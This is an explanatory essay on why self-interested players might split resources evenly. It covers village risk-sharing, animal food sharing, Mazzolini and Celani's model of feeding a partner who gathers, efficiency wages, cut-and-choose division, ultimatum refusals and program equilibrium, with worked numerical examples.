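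The threshold depends on how much more a given sum matters to a poor person than to a rich one. If the value of a sum is the sum raised to the power 0.9, which is nearly linear, the threshold in the coin-toss game is 0.93, or an expected 14 rounds. If the value is the fourth root of the sum, the threshold is 0.32. *Informal risk sharing cooperatives* reports Kimball's finding that greater risk aversion makes equal sharing easier to sustain, and Laczó proves this for any two households whose combined income is constant.

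Combined income varies when both households can have a bad year together. *Informal Insurance Arrangements in Village Economies* (Ligon, Thomas and Worrall, 1997) contrasts poor rainfall, which affects a whole village, with illness or hail damage, which may affect only a few farmers. Suppose a separate coin toss decides whether each player gets $100 or nothing. In half the rounds the players have equal amounts and neither can usefully help the other, so the average gain from sharing falls to 1.04 a round and the threshold rises to 0.74.

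Laczó also assumes that households cannot save. A farmer with a full granary could get through a bad year alone, so the threat of losing a neighbour's help would be weaker.

If γ is too low for full sharing, the players may still be able to share in part. A smaller gift lowers the dictator's payoff by less, and the first few dollars do the recipient the most good. Take the square-root example at γ = 0.5, and suppose the dictator always gives $36. This lowers the dictator's payoff by 2, from 10 to 8, and gives the recipient 6. The average payoff is 7 a round instead of 5, so a dictator who refuses to give loses an average of 2 in each later round. At γ = 0.5 the present value of those losses is also 2, which is just enough to deter refusal. If the gift were any larger, the dictator would do better by refusing. The split is unequal, but its average payoff of 7 is close to the 7.07 from an even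 split.

At γ = 0.1, the largest gift the threat can support is about $1. It never quite falls to zero in this example, because the first cent is extremely valuable to someone with nothing. In the model of Ligon and colleagues, every household always has some income, and households do not share at all if they are impatient enough and face no other penalty for breaking a promise.

Coate and Ravallion considered only arrangements in which the same pair of incomes always leads to the same transfer. Ligon and colleagues show that when full sharing is out of reach, households can do better if transfers also depend on the past. A household that gives after a good harvest can then receive a larger share of the total later. If both households next have average harvests, the earlier recipient pays something back, as if the gift had been a loan. But if a household later has such a good harvest that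 it would leave the arrangement unless its terms improved, the new terms depend only on current circumstances, and any remaining debt disappears.

Ligon and colleagues tested these models on household data collected in three villages in southern India between 1975 and 1984. In all three villages, models in which households could break their promises predicted consumption better than a model of full insurance. The version that took account of the past did better than Coate and Ravallion's in two villages, though in one of these it required an unreasonably low discount factor. A household's own income still helped explain its consumption, which suggests that villagers shared less than the model predicted.

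The tests do not show that the fear of losing future insurance was enough to keep people sharing, because Ligon and colleagues also allowed for a direct penalty, such as social stigma, for breaking a promise. They cite work by Andrew Foster and Mark Rosenzweig, based partly on the same villages, which found that altruism between households made transfers easier to sustain.

### Needs have to change places

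Even when a gift helps the recipient more than it hurts the giver, reciprocity fails if the same individual is always the one in need. Whitlock, Davis and Yeaman (2007), in *The costs and benefits of resource sharing*, use this point to explain why unrelated animals rarely share food, although animals of many species groom one another or form alliances. If fitness rises in a straight line with food, the giver loses exactly as much as the recipient gains, and reciprocal sharing cannot evolve. If extra food matters less to a well-fed animal, its gift to a hungry one can produce a net gain. But the giver benefits from repayment only if it is later hungry while its partner has food to spare, remembers the gift and is still around.

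In their basic model, each individual is in either a high state, with food to spare, or a low state. Cheaters never give. Discriminators in the high state give to a partner in the low state unless they remember that partner refusing them in the previous round. A population of discriminators can resist cheaters if

c/b < s²mf.

Here s is the chance that an individual survives and stays in the area until the next round, so s² is the chance that both partners do. The chance of remembering a refusal is m, and f is the chance that the partners' states were reversed in the previous round, so that the one now in need was then able to give.

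Suppose everyone survives and remembers. If a fresh coin toss decides each individual's state in each round, f is 1/4, and the recipient must gain more than four times what the giver loses. If each individual has a one in ten chance of changing state between rounds, f is 1/100, and the recipient must gain more than a hundred times what the giver loses. In the square-root example, the recipient of the $50 gift gains only 2.4 times what the giver loses, which is too little in both cases.

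These requirements are so severe partly because discriminators remember a refusal for only one round, so a cheater escapes punishment unless the partners' needs reverse in the next round. With the same independent coin tosses, a threat to stop sharing forever can support the $50 gift at any γ above 0.74. Whitlock and colleagues accept that a longer memory would make reciprocity more advantageous, but the partners' needs would still have to reverse before one of them forgot, died or left.

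Not every kind of variation helps. If all the animals are hungry in winter and well fed in summer, nobody has food to spare when others need it. Sharing is also harder between partners of different ages or ranks, because it must benefit both and a gift may usually be worth more to one than to the other. It is easier when partners have different resources. An animal with plenty of one food and none of another can trade with a partner in the opposite position, even if their needs never reverse.

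Kin selection avoids most of these problems. A grandmother can spread her genes by feeding a grandchild who will never feed her in return, if the food is worth enough more to the grandchild than to her to satisfy Hamilton's rule. She doesn't need to live long enough to be repaid or remember who refused her. Whitlock and colleagues therefore expected relatives to share food much more often than unrelated animals do. They considered chimpanzees and vampire bats the only well-supported cases of reciprocal food sharing outside humans, and thought kinship explained part of the sharing in both.

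### Selfishness remains an equilibrium

Players may fail to share even when they are patient and the surplus is large. If one player always keeps everything, the other's best reply at any discount factor is to do the same, because splitting evenly loses 2.93 and never brings anything back. At γ = 0.9, two players who always share can expect a total of about 71 each, compared with 50 each for two who always keep, but neither keeper can gain by changing alone.

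Selfishness can also persist in the evolutionary models. In Nowak's analysis of direct reciprocity, a population of constant defectors can always resist tit-for-tat, and in the model of Whitlock and colleagues, rare discriminators cannot spread among cheaters. *Mutual Insurance in the Village and Beyond* (Bell, Gersbach and Haller, 2024) likewise notes that it is always possible for households to end up living on their own incomes. Many other equilibria lie between the extremes. Patient players with square-root values could settle on gifts of $10, $30 or $50, and the self-enforcement condition alone does not determine which.

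## A model in which sharing keeps the partner able to earn

A gift can also produce a surplus by keeping the recipient fit to work. Mazzolini and Celani modeled this possibility with vampire bats in mind, since a bat that comes home hungry often gets blood from a roost-mate. In their model, a unit of food is worth the same to everyone, and the players care only about their own food and don't keep track of who shared in the past. A player may still do best to split evenly, because a starved partner can't gather food for either of them.

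### The rules

Two players meet for an uncertain number of rounds. In each round, one of them is randomly made the proposer, who gathers food and divides it, while the other, the bystander, waits. The first player is the proposer with probability q = (1 + s)/2, where s is the degree of specialisation. At s = 0 the players gather equally often, at s = 0.8 the first player gathers in 90 per cent of rounds, and at s = 1 the first player always gathers. When s is negative, the second player gathers more often.

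A healthy proposer finds an amount a of food, and an exhausted one finds nothing. The proposer and partner then play a dictator game in which the proposer can either split the food evenly or keep (1 + δ)/2 of it and leave (1 − δ)/2. A player who eats at least a threshold amount θ (theta) is healthy in the next round, and one who eats less is exhausted.

Suppose a is 10 units of food and θ is 5. An even split gives both players just enough. If the proposer keeps more than 5, the bystander enters the next round exhausted. This does no damage if the same proposer gathers again, since they find another 10 units and can restore the bystander to health by splitting them evenly. But if the exhausted player is randomly chosen to gather, neither player eats, so both are exhausted and can never find food again.

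### The proposer's choice

Either split leaves the proposer healthy, so a proposer who gathers again next round will be in the same position whichever one they choose. The selfish split brings an extra aδ/2 immediately. The even split pays off only if the bystander gathers next, because a healthy bystander will find food and an exhausted one will end the supply for both. Let p be the chance that the bystander gathers next, and let V be the total food the proposer can expect from then on if the bystander is healthy. The proposer should split evenly if

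γpV > aδ/2.

V depends on how the players will divide food later. If they always split evenly, each gets a/2 per round, so V is (a/2)/(1 − γ) and the condition becomes

pγ/(1 − γ) > δ.

The expected number of later rounds is γ/(1 − γ), so the left side is the expected number of times the partner will gather in future. When the selfish option is to take everything (δ = 1), sharing is the better choice if that number is above 1.

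The player who gathers more often has less reason to share, because their partner gathers in only (1 − |s|)/2 of rounds, where |s| is the size of s without its sign. Putting this into the condition and solving for γ gives Mazzolini and Celani's rule for when both players should be generous:

γ > 2δ/(1 − |s| + 2δ).

With δ = 1 and s = 0, sharing is optimal only if γ is above 2/3, which means the game is expected to last more than three rounds. At γ = 0.8, two players who always share can expect 25 units each. A proposer who takes all 10 units gains 5, but there is an even chance that the exhausted partner gathers next. The expected loss is 0.8 × 0.5 × 25, or 10 units, so the proposer should share. At γ = 0.5, the gain is still 5, but each player can expect only 10 units from always sharing. The expected loss is 0.5 × 0.5 × 10, or 2.5 units, so the proposer should take everything.

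A proposer who always takes everything can expect 16.7 units at γ = 0.8 and 13.3 at γ = 0.5. At γ = 0.5, sharing would give the proposer only 10 units, but taking everything leaves the bystander with nothing, so the pair collects 13.3 units instead of 20. Before chance picks the first proposer, each player would expect 6.7 units if both were selfish and 10 if both shared. Both would therefore like to promise to share, but whoever became the proposer would want to break the promise.

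Letting the players remember and retaliate would not lower the threshold of 2/3. A proposer who always takes everything gets 10/(1 − γ/2) whatever the partner does, because a starving partner has nothing to withhold. When γ is below 2/3, this is more than the proposer would get if both always shared.

Thresholds for other cases follow from the same rule.

| Inequity strength (δ) | Specialisation (s) | Extra food from one selfish split of 10 | Both can share if γ is above | Expected rounds at that γ |
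|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 | 1.25 | 0.33 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 2.5 | 0.50 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 5 | 0.67 | 3 |
| 0.25 | 0.8 | 1.25 | 0.71 | 3.5 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 5 | 0.91 | 11 |

### When one player gathers more often

If one player gathers much more often than the other, it can be best for that player to be selfish and for the other to be generous. Mazzolini and Celani call this exploitation. When s is 0 or more, their solution has three regions.

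| Optimal behaviour | Condition |
|---|---|
| Both players are selfish | γ < 2δ/(1 + s + 2·max(0, δ − s)) |
| The first player is selfish and the second shares | 2δ/(1 + s) < γ < 2δ/(1 − s + 2δ) |
| Both players share | γ > 2δ/(1 − s + 2δ) |

The middle region exists only if s is larger than δ, so it disappears at δ = 1. At that value, a bystander gets nothing from a selfish proposer and therefore has no reason to keep that proposer healthy.

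With δ = 0.25 and s = 0.8, the selfish split of 10 units is 6.25 and 3.75, and exploitation is optimal for γ between about 0.28 and 0.71. At γ = 0.5, the first player gains 1.25 units from a selfish split, and their expected loss is only about 0.5 units because the second player has a one in ten chance of gathering next. If the second player gathers first, a selfish split would also gain them 1.25 units, but it would starve the partner who does nearly all the gathering. The second player would lose about 3.1 units on average, so they share.

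The first player can then expect 11.4 units from the first time they gather, and the second player 6.8. If both shared, each would get 10. The second player therefore loses more from exploitation than the first gains, but can't do better by changing only their own behaviour.

The rules don't allow lasting exploitation, in which one player keeps giving and the other keeps taking. Once the first player has made a selfish division, the second is exhausted and stays so, because the first never leaves more than 3.75 units, which is below the threshold. The second player can therefore be generous only before the first player's first turn. If the second player is randomly picked to gather after that, both starve. At γ = 0.5 the game will probably end before this happens, so the first player accepts the risk.

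At s = 1 the first player always gathers, so it never needs the bystander to be healthy. The threshold for generosity rises to 1, and since γ is always below 1, the first player never shares.

Artificial agents in a similar position behave the same way unless their designers change their goals. In *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024), one agent has all the food and can eat it or pass it to a partner that can't reach any. A simple analysis suggests that the first agent won't share if it regulates only its own energy level. In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025), letting the agent observe its partner's energy level was not enough to keep both alive. Both survived much longer when the partner's hunger also disturbed the internal state the first agent regulates.

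Sanyal (2026), in *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, calculated that in a one-step version, this link needed a coupling strength of about 0.91 for the agent to switch from eating to passing. In a longer game, coupled agents fetched food and carried it to their partner, but coupling did not guarantee a rescue when the agents used up energy faster. These agents share because their designers gave them something like a social preference, whereas Mazzolini and Celani's players share for the sake of their own food supply.

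### Scarcity and plenty

Sharing can pay only if an even split keeps the bystander healthy and a selfish split doesn't. Mazzolini and Celani express this as a condition on abundance:

1 − δ < 2θ/a ≤ 1.

If a player needs 5 units to stay healthy and δ is 0.5, generosity can be optimal only if a is at least 10 and less than 20. When a healthy proposer finds only 8 units, an even split gives each player 4 and leaves both exhausted, whereas a selfish proposer keeps 6 and can go on gathering. When the proposer finds 20 units, a selfish split leaves the bystander with 5, which is enough to stay healthy. An even split would leave the proposer with 5 fewer units and bring no later benefit. At δ = 1 there is no upper limit, because a selfish proposer leaves the bystander nothing however much there is.

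Between the two limits, abundance does not affect the thresholds for γ, because doubling the food doubles both the gain from a selfish split and the loss that may follow.

The abundance condition also exposes a weakness in the model as an explanation of even splits. If the proposer finds 15 units, an even split gives the bystander 7.5, and the selfish split at δ = 0.5 gives 3.75. A proposer who could divide the food freely would give 5, which would keep the bystander just as healthy as 7.5 and leave the proposer 2.5 units more than an even split. Mazzolini and Celani don't allow this option. Giving the bystander just enough to stay healthy means giving half only when a is exactly 2θ, as it is in their main analysis, where a = 1 and θ = 1/2. The model gives a selfish proposer a good reason to keep the partner fed, but half is the best amount to give only in this special case or when the proposer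 can't choose a split between the selfish and even ones.

### Breaking the link between food and health

Mazzolini and Celani weakened the link between food and health to test whether it was responsible for the sharing. With probability η (eta), a player's health was decided by chance, and otherwise it was decided by food. They solved this version numerically for four combinations of s and δ. The higher η was, the higher γ had to be for mutual sharing to be optimal. At η = 1, food had no effect on health, and selfishness was optimal for every γ, as it is for the permanent dictator. The result did not depend on how often the random draw made a player healthy.

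Replacing the dictator game with an ultimatum game did not change the optimal divisions. A bystander who refuses gets no food now and starves the proposer too, so neither can ever gather again. Accepting a small share keeps the proposer healthy, and the proposer may leave the bystander something in later rounds. The bystander therefore never does better by refusing, and a proposer who knows this can ignore the possibility of refusal. If the players lost only one meal after a refusal, instead of all future food, a threat to refuse might be more believable.

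### What "optimal" means in this model

The rule for mutual generosity assumes that the partner will share when their turn comes. Suppose δ = 1 and s = 0, but the partner always takes everything. The proposer gains nothing by keeping this partner healthy, so the best reply is to take everything too. Mutual selfishness is therefore also an equilibrium at every γ. At γ = 0.8, for example, sharing would give each player 25 units, while selfishness gives the first proposer 16.7 and the bystander nothing.

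Mazzolini and Celani's derivation shows how common this is. Mutual selfishness is an equilibrium whenever

γ < 2δ/(1 + |s|).

At s = 0 this covers every possible γ if δ is at least 1/2, which means the selfish proposer keeps at least three quarters of the food. Mutual selfishness and mutual sharing are both equilibria when δ is larger than |s| and γ lies between 2δ/(1 − |s| + 2δ) and 2δ/(1 + |s|). In that range, Mazzolini and Celani call sharing optimal because it gives both players a higher payoff, whichever of them is gathering.

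This is a weaker claim than strict dominance. A player who expects the other to be selfish may do best by being selfish too, even though both would prefer to share. As with the insurance arrangements between farmers, the theory shows that sharing can last, but not that players will start sharing.

The case for sharing is stronger when even a selfish partner leaves something. At δ = 0.25, s = 0 and γ = 0.8, a partner who always makes the selfish split leaves 3.75 units out of 10. Once this partner starts to gather, the proposer can expect 6.25 units in total. The partner has an even chance of gathering next, so keeping them healthy is worth 0.8 × 0.5 × 6.25, or 2.5 units, while an even split gives up only 1.25. The proposer should therefore share whether or not the partner will. With equal turns, this holds whenever γ is above 2δ, which is possible only if δ is below 1/2. Sharing thus depends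 least on trust when the selfish split is mild, and most when it takes everything, as in the ordinary dictator game.

Mazzolini and Celani suggest that animals could learn these strategies by trial and error during their lives, which would be much faster than evolution. But they solved equations for the best strategies and did not simulate animals learning them. If two learners both began by taking everything, either one would do worse by sharing while the other did not.

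Learning agents sometimes discover a cooperative arrangement when the setting gives them a chance to try it. Garbus and Pollack (2023), in *Emergent Resource Exchange and Tolerated Theft Behavior using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, simulated foraging agents that learned to trade by dropping resources for one another to pick up. A campfire made this possible by giving the agents a reason to gather and enough time to experiment. The agents learned to keep their trading partners from cheating them, but a third agent could sometimes take the goods. Trading differs from feeding a partner who will later gather, so the experiment provides little evidence about which equilibrium Mazzolini and Celani's players would reach.

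### Whether the cost equals the benefit

An even split seems to fail all five of Nowak's conditions, because the giver loses as much as the partner gains, yet the players in Mazzolini and Celani's model share. The two researchers present this as a difference between their model and the classical theories.

The cost and the benefit are equal only if one counts only the food eaten in the current round. Nowak's costs and benefits measure fitness, so they should include what happens to a player later. With δ = 1, s = 0 and γ = 0.8 again, and with the players sharing in all other rounds, an even split gives the bystander 5 more units immediately than if the proposer took everything, and 10 more in expected later food, for a total of 15. The proposer gives up 5 units immediately but gains the same 10 later, for a net gain of 5. Together they gain 20 units of food that they would otherwise never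 have gathered.

Sharing therefore creates a surplus in this model, consistent with the rule that repeated sharing needs one. The surplus arises because the division affects how much there will be to divide later. A gift can create a surplus even if the players are not risk averse and don't value food more when they are hungry.

### Wages that feed the worker

Economists had described a similar reason for generosity long before. Harvey Leibenstein argued in *Economic Backwardness and Economic Growth* (1957) that in very poor countries a worker's output depends on how well they eat, so an employer may profit by paying more than a hungry worker would accept. This is an early version of the efficiency wage, which an employer sets above the going rate to make workers more productive.

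Suppose a labourer on $2 a day can do one unit of work, a labourer on $4 can do eight, and one on $6 can do ten. A unit of work then costs the employer $2.00, $0.50 and $0.60 respectively. The best wage for the employer is $4, even if other people are willing to work for $2.

Partha Dasgupta and Debraj Ray developed the idea in *Inequality as a Determinant of Malnutrition and Unemployment* (1986). People who own some land can partly feed themselves, while landless people must buy all their food from their wages, so keeping a landless worker fit costs an employer more. When land is very unequally distributed, employers who feed some workers well to keep them productive may therefore give the landless no work, leaving them too hungry to compete for it.

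An employer owns what the worker produces and so, unlike Mazzolini and Celani's proposer, does not depend on the worker's generosity later. The employer also has no reason to pay half of the output rather than the wage that minimizes the cost of each unit of work. Paying more so that a worker can eat better may not pay off if the food takes weeks to make the worker stronger, because the worker may have moved to another farm by then.

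### Investing in by-products

Biologists call a related idea pseudo-reciprocity. *The Benefits of Mutualism* (Connor, 1995) defines it as helping another individual to make them more likely to do something that serves their own interests and incidentally benefits the helper. Connor calls this investing in by-product benefits. A partner in ordinary reciprocity can cheat by taking help and not returning it, but neither side can cheat in pseudo-reciprocity because the partner only has to do what is already in their own interest.

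Leimar and McNamara (2023), in *Game theory in biology*, credit Connor with coining the term "pseudo-reciprocity" and seeing how widely it might apply. One of their examples is a plant or insect that feeds ants. The ants protect it from enemies just by foraging nearby, and don't need to intend anything in return. Leimar and McNamara note that biologists have mostly developed the idea through general reasoning and have built few explicit game-theory models of it.

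Mazzolini and Celani's game includes pseudo-reciprocity but isn't limited to it. A healthy partner gathers food for their own benefit, and if δ is below 1, even a selfish partner leaves some of it. When these leftovers alone make it worthwhile to feed the partner, as at δ = 0.25 and γ = 0.8, the generosity is an investment in a by-product. At δ = 1 there are no leftovers, so the proposer gets a return only if the partner later decides to share. The partner may not, but one who expects enough further rounds of sharing has their own reason to share.

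Reciprocity and pseudo-reciprocity are hard to separate in nature. The biologist Gerald Carter, in a 2023 post about his research titled *New paper*, argues that choosing between them is a false dichotomy. Saving a friend's life makes them more willing to help in return and also keeps them alive to do so. It also preserves incidental benefits, such as having someone else there to spot a predator.

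In *A cryptic role for reciprocal helping in a cooperatively breeding bird*, Earl, Carter and colleagues (2025) reported signs of both from a 20-year study of superb starlings in Kenya. These birds often help at the nests of unrelated group members, and adults in larger groups survive better, so a helper may benefit just from having more birds around. But the researchers found that this could not explain why individuals kept helping particular unrelated birds. They observed reciprocal helping in 142 of the 528 pairs in which they could have seen it, with an average gap of 272 days between help given and help received. After adjusting for kinship, they estimated that helping rates were 169 per cent higher in reciprocating pairs. The study is observational, so it can't show that a bird helped because it had received help earlier.

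### Partners who need each other

The closest older idea to mutual sharing at δ = 1 is probably partnership, as Ilan Eshel and Avner Shaked defined it. Two individuals are partners if each does best by helping the other because the help makes it more likely that they will still be together later. Neither needs to keep track of past help. Each benefits from keeping the other alive, partly because the other will later help for the same reason.

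Barclay (2025), in *Partner choice increases observed reciprocity-based cooperation but decreases unobserved stake-based cooperation*, treats partnership and pseudo-reciprocity as names for the same general principle, that it pays to protect anyone whose continued existence benefits you. Barclay gives a simple rule for two individuals who already cooperate. In each round, each pays a cost c and receives a benefit b, and the chance of another round is w. If one of them is about to die or become unable to cooperate, the other should pay to save them as long as the price is less than

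(b − c)/(1 − w).

With b = 3, c = 1 and w = 0.8, saving a partner is worth giving up as much as 10. The partner doesn't need to know who saved them, because the return comes from cooperation that would have continued anyway.

A partner is worth less if they can be replaced. With a three in four chance of finding an equally good replacement, the most it is worth giving up to keep the partner falls from 10 to 2.5. Barclay connects this with the "Banker's Paradox", in which the people who most need help are the worst credit risks. Mazzolini and Celani's proposer cannot replace an exhausted partner, so a partner's survival is as valuable as it could be in their model. If a healthy stranger could replace a bystander too weak to gather, the proposer would have much less reason to share.

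### Two players and two states of health

A larger group would change the proposer's choice in other ways too. When several players gather food, losing one of them does not necessarily cut off the supply. Feeding a hungry member also benefits everyone with whom that member later shares, so each player may prefer to leave the feeding to somebody else. Mazzolini and Celani propose adding more players, more ways to divide the food and intermediate states of health. They expect the equations would then be too complicated to solve exactly, so researchers would have to solve the game by computer.

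The best gift also depends on the sharp threshold for health. With a threshold of 5 units, a player who gets 4.9 is as badly off as one who gets nothing, and a player who gets 9 is no stronger than one who gets 5. If strength rose gradually with food, a small gift could bring a small return, and the best gift might be anything from nothing to more than half. Sharing is also more valuable because starvation is permanent. If an exhausted player could recover without help after missing a turn, a selfish proposer would lose less.

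One way to replace the threshold with something gradual is to let wealth grow in proportion to itself. *Cooperation Evolution in Random Multiplicative Environments* (2008) argues that in this setting players can prolong their own survival by unconditionally giving away part of what they have. Suppose that each round a coin toss either doubles a player's wealth or cuts it by 60 per cent. One good round and one bad round leave the player with 80 per cent of what they started with, so over time a lone player will almost certainly be ruined. Now suppose two players toss separate coins and divide their combined wealth evenly after every round. In a typical run of four rounds, both win once, both lose once and their results differ twice, which multiplies their wealth by 2 × 0.4 × 1.2 × 1.2, or about 1.15.

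Pooling therefore makes a typical player's wealth grow slowly instead of shrinking slowly towards nothing. But average wealth rises by 20 per cent a round with or without pooling, because without it a few very lucky players become enormously rich. If players care only about their expected wealth, pooling helps them in this example only if ruin would stop them from earning. Sharing is worthwhile for Mazzolini and Celani's players for the same reason, since it keeps them able to earn.

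Evolutionary models can include a similar effect without any player looking ahead. *Evolutionary dynamics with game transitions* (2019) studies populations in which players' current behaviour determines which game they play next. These transitions change Nowak's condition for networks from b/c > k to b/c > k − k′, where k′ measures their effect. If mutual cooperation leads to a more profitable game and defection to a less profitable one, even a slight difference between the games can make cooperation much easier to sustain. The paper relates this to what biologists call partner-fidelity feedback, in which helping a partner makes it fitter and so eventually benefits the helper.

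## Rules that make an equal split optimal in a single game

Keeping a partner fit to work is worthwhile only if there may be another round. In a single game, a player who maximises their own payoff will split evenly only if the rules immediately penalise selfishness. The most familiar such rule lets one person cut a cake and the other choose a piece.

### Letting the recipient choose first

Suppose the dictator sorts $10 into two piles and the recipient picks one. If the piles are $7 and $3, a recipient who wants money takes the $7. Any unequal split leaves the dictator with the smaller pile, so the dictator does best by putting $5 in each. Jansma (2023) notes in *A Compositional Game to Fairly Divide Homogeneous Cake* that the United Nations has used this rule to divide oceans.

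The dictator needs a belief about what the recipient will do, but it can be a weak one. If the larger pile is x and the recipient takes it with probability r, the dictator expects

r(10 − x) + (1 − r)x = 10r + (1 − 2r)x.

For any r above 1/2, this falls as x rises, so equal piles are best. They also guarantee the dictator $5 whichever pile the recipient takes.

Both players value a dollar equally, but they may value parts of a cake differently. *An Algorithmic Framework for Strategic Fair Division* (2013) points out that a cutter who knows the chooser's tastes can often do better than by cutting two pieces the cutter values equally. For example, a cake might be half chocolate and half vanilla, with a cutter who likes both equally and a chooser who wants only chocolate. The cutter can put slightly more than half the chocolate in one piece and everything else in the other. The chooser takes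 the first piece, leaving the cutter almost three quarters of the cake.

With more than two people, the cutter can pick last, as in a cake example from the university lecture notes *Distributive Justice*. The cutter then gets the smallest slice, so does best to cut equal ones. Repeating cut-and-choose in pairs can give unequal shares. If the first chooser has to divide their half with a third person, the shares are a half, a quarter and a quarter. Jansma solves this by requiring whoever holds the largest piece to cut next. The first player then does best to cut the cake into one third and two thirds, and whoever gets the larger piece halves it with the third player.

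### Choosing before the roles are known

If the recipient picked a pile by tossing a coin, r would be 1/2 and the dictator would get $5 on average, however the money was divided. The same is true for each of two players who agree on a division before a coin toss decides who gets which part. If they value money in proportion to its amount, they have no reason to prefer one division to another.

They should prefer an even split if each extra dollar matters less than the one before. When u(x) is the value of x dollars and M is the sum, each player's expected value is

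½u(x) + ½u(M − x).

Moving a dollar from the larger part to the smaller adds more value to the smaller part than it removes from the larger, so the expected value is highest when the parts are equal. With $100 and the square-root values used earlier, the expected value is 5 for a split of $100 and $0, 6.92 for $70 and $30, and 7.07 for $50 each.

The coin must also be fair. With the same square-root values, a player with a 70 per cent chance of becoming the dictator would want the dictator to keep about $84, while the other player would want the dictator to keep about $16, so they would have to bargain.

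Philosophers and economists have used this kind of choice to define fairness. Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, trace one version to a few lines in a 1953 paper by the economist John Harsanyi. His impartial observer ranks social arrangements as if equally likely to be anyone in them. The philosopher John Rawls imagined people choosing the rules of their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own position in it. He argued that they should make the worst position as good as possible instead of averaging over all the positions. This rule favours an equal split of $100 even if every dollar has the same value.

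An agreement to share won't hold after the coin toss unless something enforces it, because the dictator then faces the ordinary dictator game with the same payoffs. A penalty of at least $50 for breaking the agreement would enforce it. The players could also give the money to a third party before the toss, with instructions to pay each of them half.

The game theorist Ken Binmore makes the same objection to Harsanyi and Rawls. In *Social Contract I*, Binmore (1989) asked why people should consider themselves committed to a deal they only imagine making. In *The Origins of Fair Play*, Binmore (2007) complained that Harsanyi and Rawls each invented an enforcer, which Harsanyi called "moral commitment" and Rawls called "natural duty". He thinks that without real enforcement an agreement must be an equilibrium, and that repeated play is what makes sharing an equilibrium.

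Binmore still applies the veil of ignorance to cases where people really do choose before they know their roles, such as two foragers who agree to share food without knowing which of them will come home hungry. He suggests that human ideas of fairness grew out of such arrangements and help people settle on one of the many equilibria of a repeated game. If he is right, fairness helps explain why patient players might settle on giving $50 rather than $10, but it doesn't give the winner of a single coin toss a selfish reason to share.

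### Fines and refusals

An outsider can make an even split optimal by fining any dictator who keeps more than half. Suppose there is $10 to divide and the fine is a flat F dollars. A dictator who breaks the rule does best by taking everything, which leaves 10 − F dollars after the fine. An even split leaves $5, which is at least as much if F is $5 or more. If the outsider catches only one offender in four, the fine must be at least $20. A graduated fine also works if it exceeds $1 for each dollar the dictator keeps above $5.

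In an ultimatum game, the recipient can impose a penalty by refusing. Suppose the recipient always accepts half but refuses a smaller offer of y dollars with probability r. The proposer can expect (1 − r)(10 − y) from the smaller offer, so an even split is at least as good when

r ≥ (5 − y)/(10 − y).

| Offer out of $10 | Chance of refusal that makes half at least as good | Dislike of being behind (α) above which a recipient refuses |
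|---|---|---|
| $0 | 50% | 0 |
| $1 | 44% | 0.125 |
| $2 | 38% | 0.33 |
| $3 | 29% | 0.75 |
| $4 | 17% | 2 |

A proposer who cares only about the average payoff gains just $1 by offering $4 instead of an even split, so a small risk of refusal is enough to make the even split better. A proposer who values money by its square root would prefer an even split to offering $1 if the chance of refusal were about 25 per cent.

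A self-interested recipient's threat to refuse isn't credible because, as backward induction showed, they would take even $1 rather than nothing. A threat to punish the dictator at one's own expense isn't credible either, because the punisher would have to pay after the money has been divided.

Recipients can credibly threaten to refuse an offer if they dislike getting less than the proposer. The last column of the table applies the Fehr-Schmidt model, in which a recipient refuses y dollars if y is less than α(10 − 2y), where α measures the strength of that dislike. A proposer who cares only about money may therefore do best to offer half, but only if enough recipients care about more than money.

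A recipient's veto gives a first player who maximises their own payoff a reason to split evenly only if refusal reduces that payoff. *Dictator game giving* (Bolton, Katok and Zwick, 1998) describes the impunity game, in which the first player chooses between an even split and a division that favours them but leaves the recipient something. A recipient who refuses the uneven division gets nothing, but the first player still keeps their own part. An own-payoff maximiser choosing between keeping $9 and keeping $5 therefore takes the $9, however likely the recipient is to refuse.

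A refusal destroys all of the proposer's money in the ultimatum game and none of it in the impunity game. More generally, if a refusal destroys a fraction k of the proposer's money, r in the formula above becomes rk. If k is 1/2, the recipient must refuse an offer of $1 about 89 per cent of the time for an equal split to earn the proposer as much on average. If k is below 1/2, a proposer who can offer nothing earns more by keeping everything than by splitting equally, even if the recipient is certain to refuse. The expected loss from a refusal is therefore what deters low offers. This fits an earlier experiment that Bolton and colleagues review, in which pairs followed the selfish equilibrium in 30 per cent of late-round ultimatum games and in every late-round impunity game.

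### Programs that read each other

A recipient's threat and a promise made before a coin toss both fail because, when the time comes, carrying them out isn't in the interest of the player who made them. Players can solve this by committing themselves in advance, and each can make that commitment conditional on the other's. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* gives legal contracts as an everyday example, since each side is bound only if the other is.

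In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) showed how computer programs that can read each other's text could sustain cooperation in a single game. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player submits a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and otherwise defects. A player who submits anything else will face defection and do worse than under mutual cooperation. The two identical programs are therefore a program equilibrium, which *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) defines as a set of programs from which no player gains by changing only their own.

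Tennenholtz proved a general version of this result. Programs can support any outcome of a game in equilibrium as long as each player gets at least as much as they could secure if all the others tried to minimize their payoff. In the ordinary dictator game, the dictator can secure the full $10 whatever program the recipient submits, so keeping everything is still the only equilibrium outcome.

Sharing can be optimal if the players act through programs and either player might become the dictator. Suppose both submit programs, and a coin toss then decides whose program divides $100. Each program splits the money equally if the other program is identical and otherwise takes everything. If each player values money at its square root, each has an expected value of 7.07. A player who switches to a program that always takes everything has an expected value of only 5, because the other program will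 no longer share. This makes sharing an equilibrium without a second round, an outside enforcer or social preferences. If value is linear in money, both programs yield $50 on average, so a player loses nothing by switching.

Requiring an exact match makes this arrangement fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) notes that two such programs will defect against each other if one is written in C++ and the other in Python. A more tolerant program would consider what the other program does instead of how it is written.

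### Two answers to the same rule

One natural rule, "share if they would share with me", doesn't determine what two players do when both use it. Both players follow the rule if they both share or both take, so it excludes only one sharing while the other takes. If each player is a program that decides by simulating the other, each will simulate the other simulating it, and so on forever.

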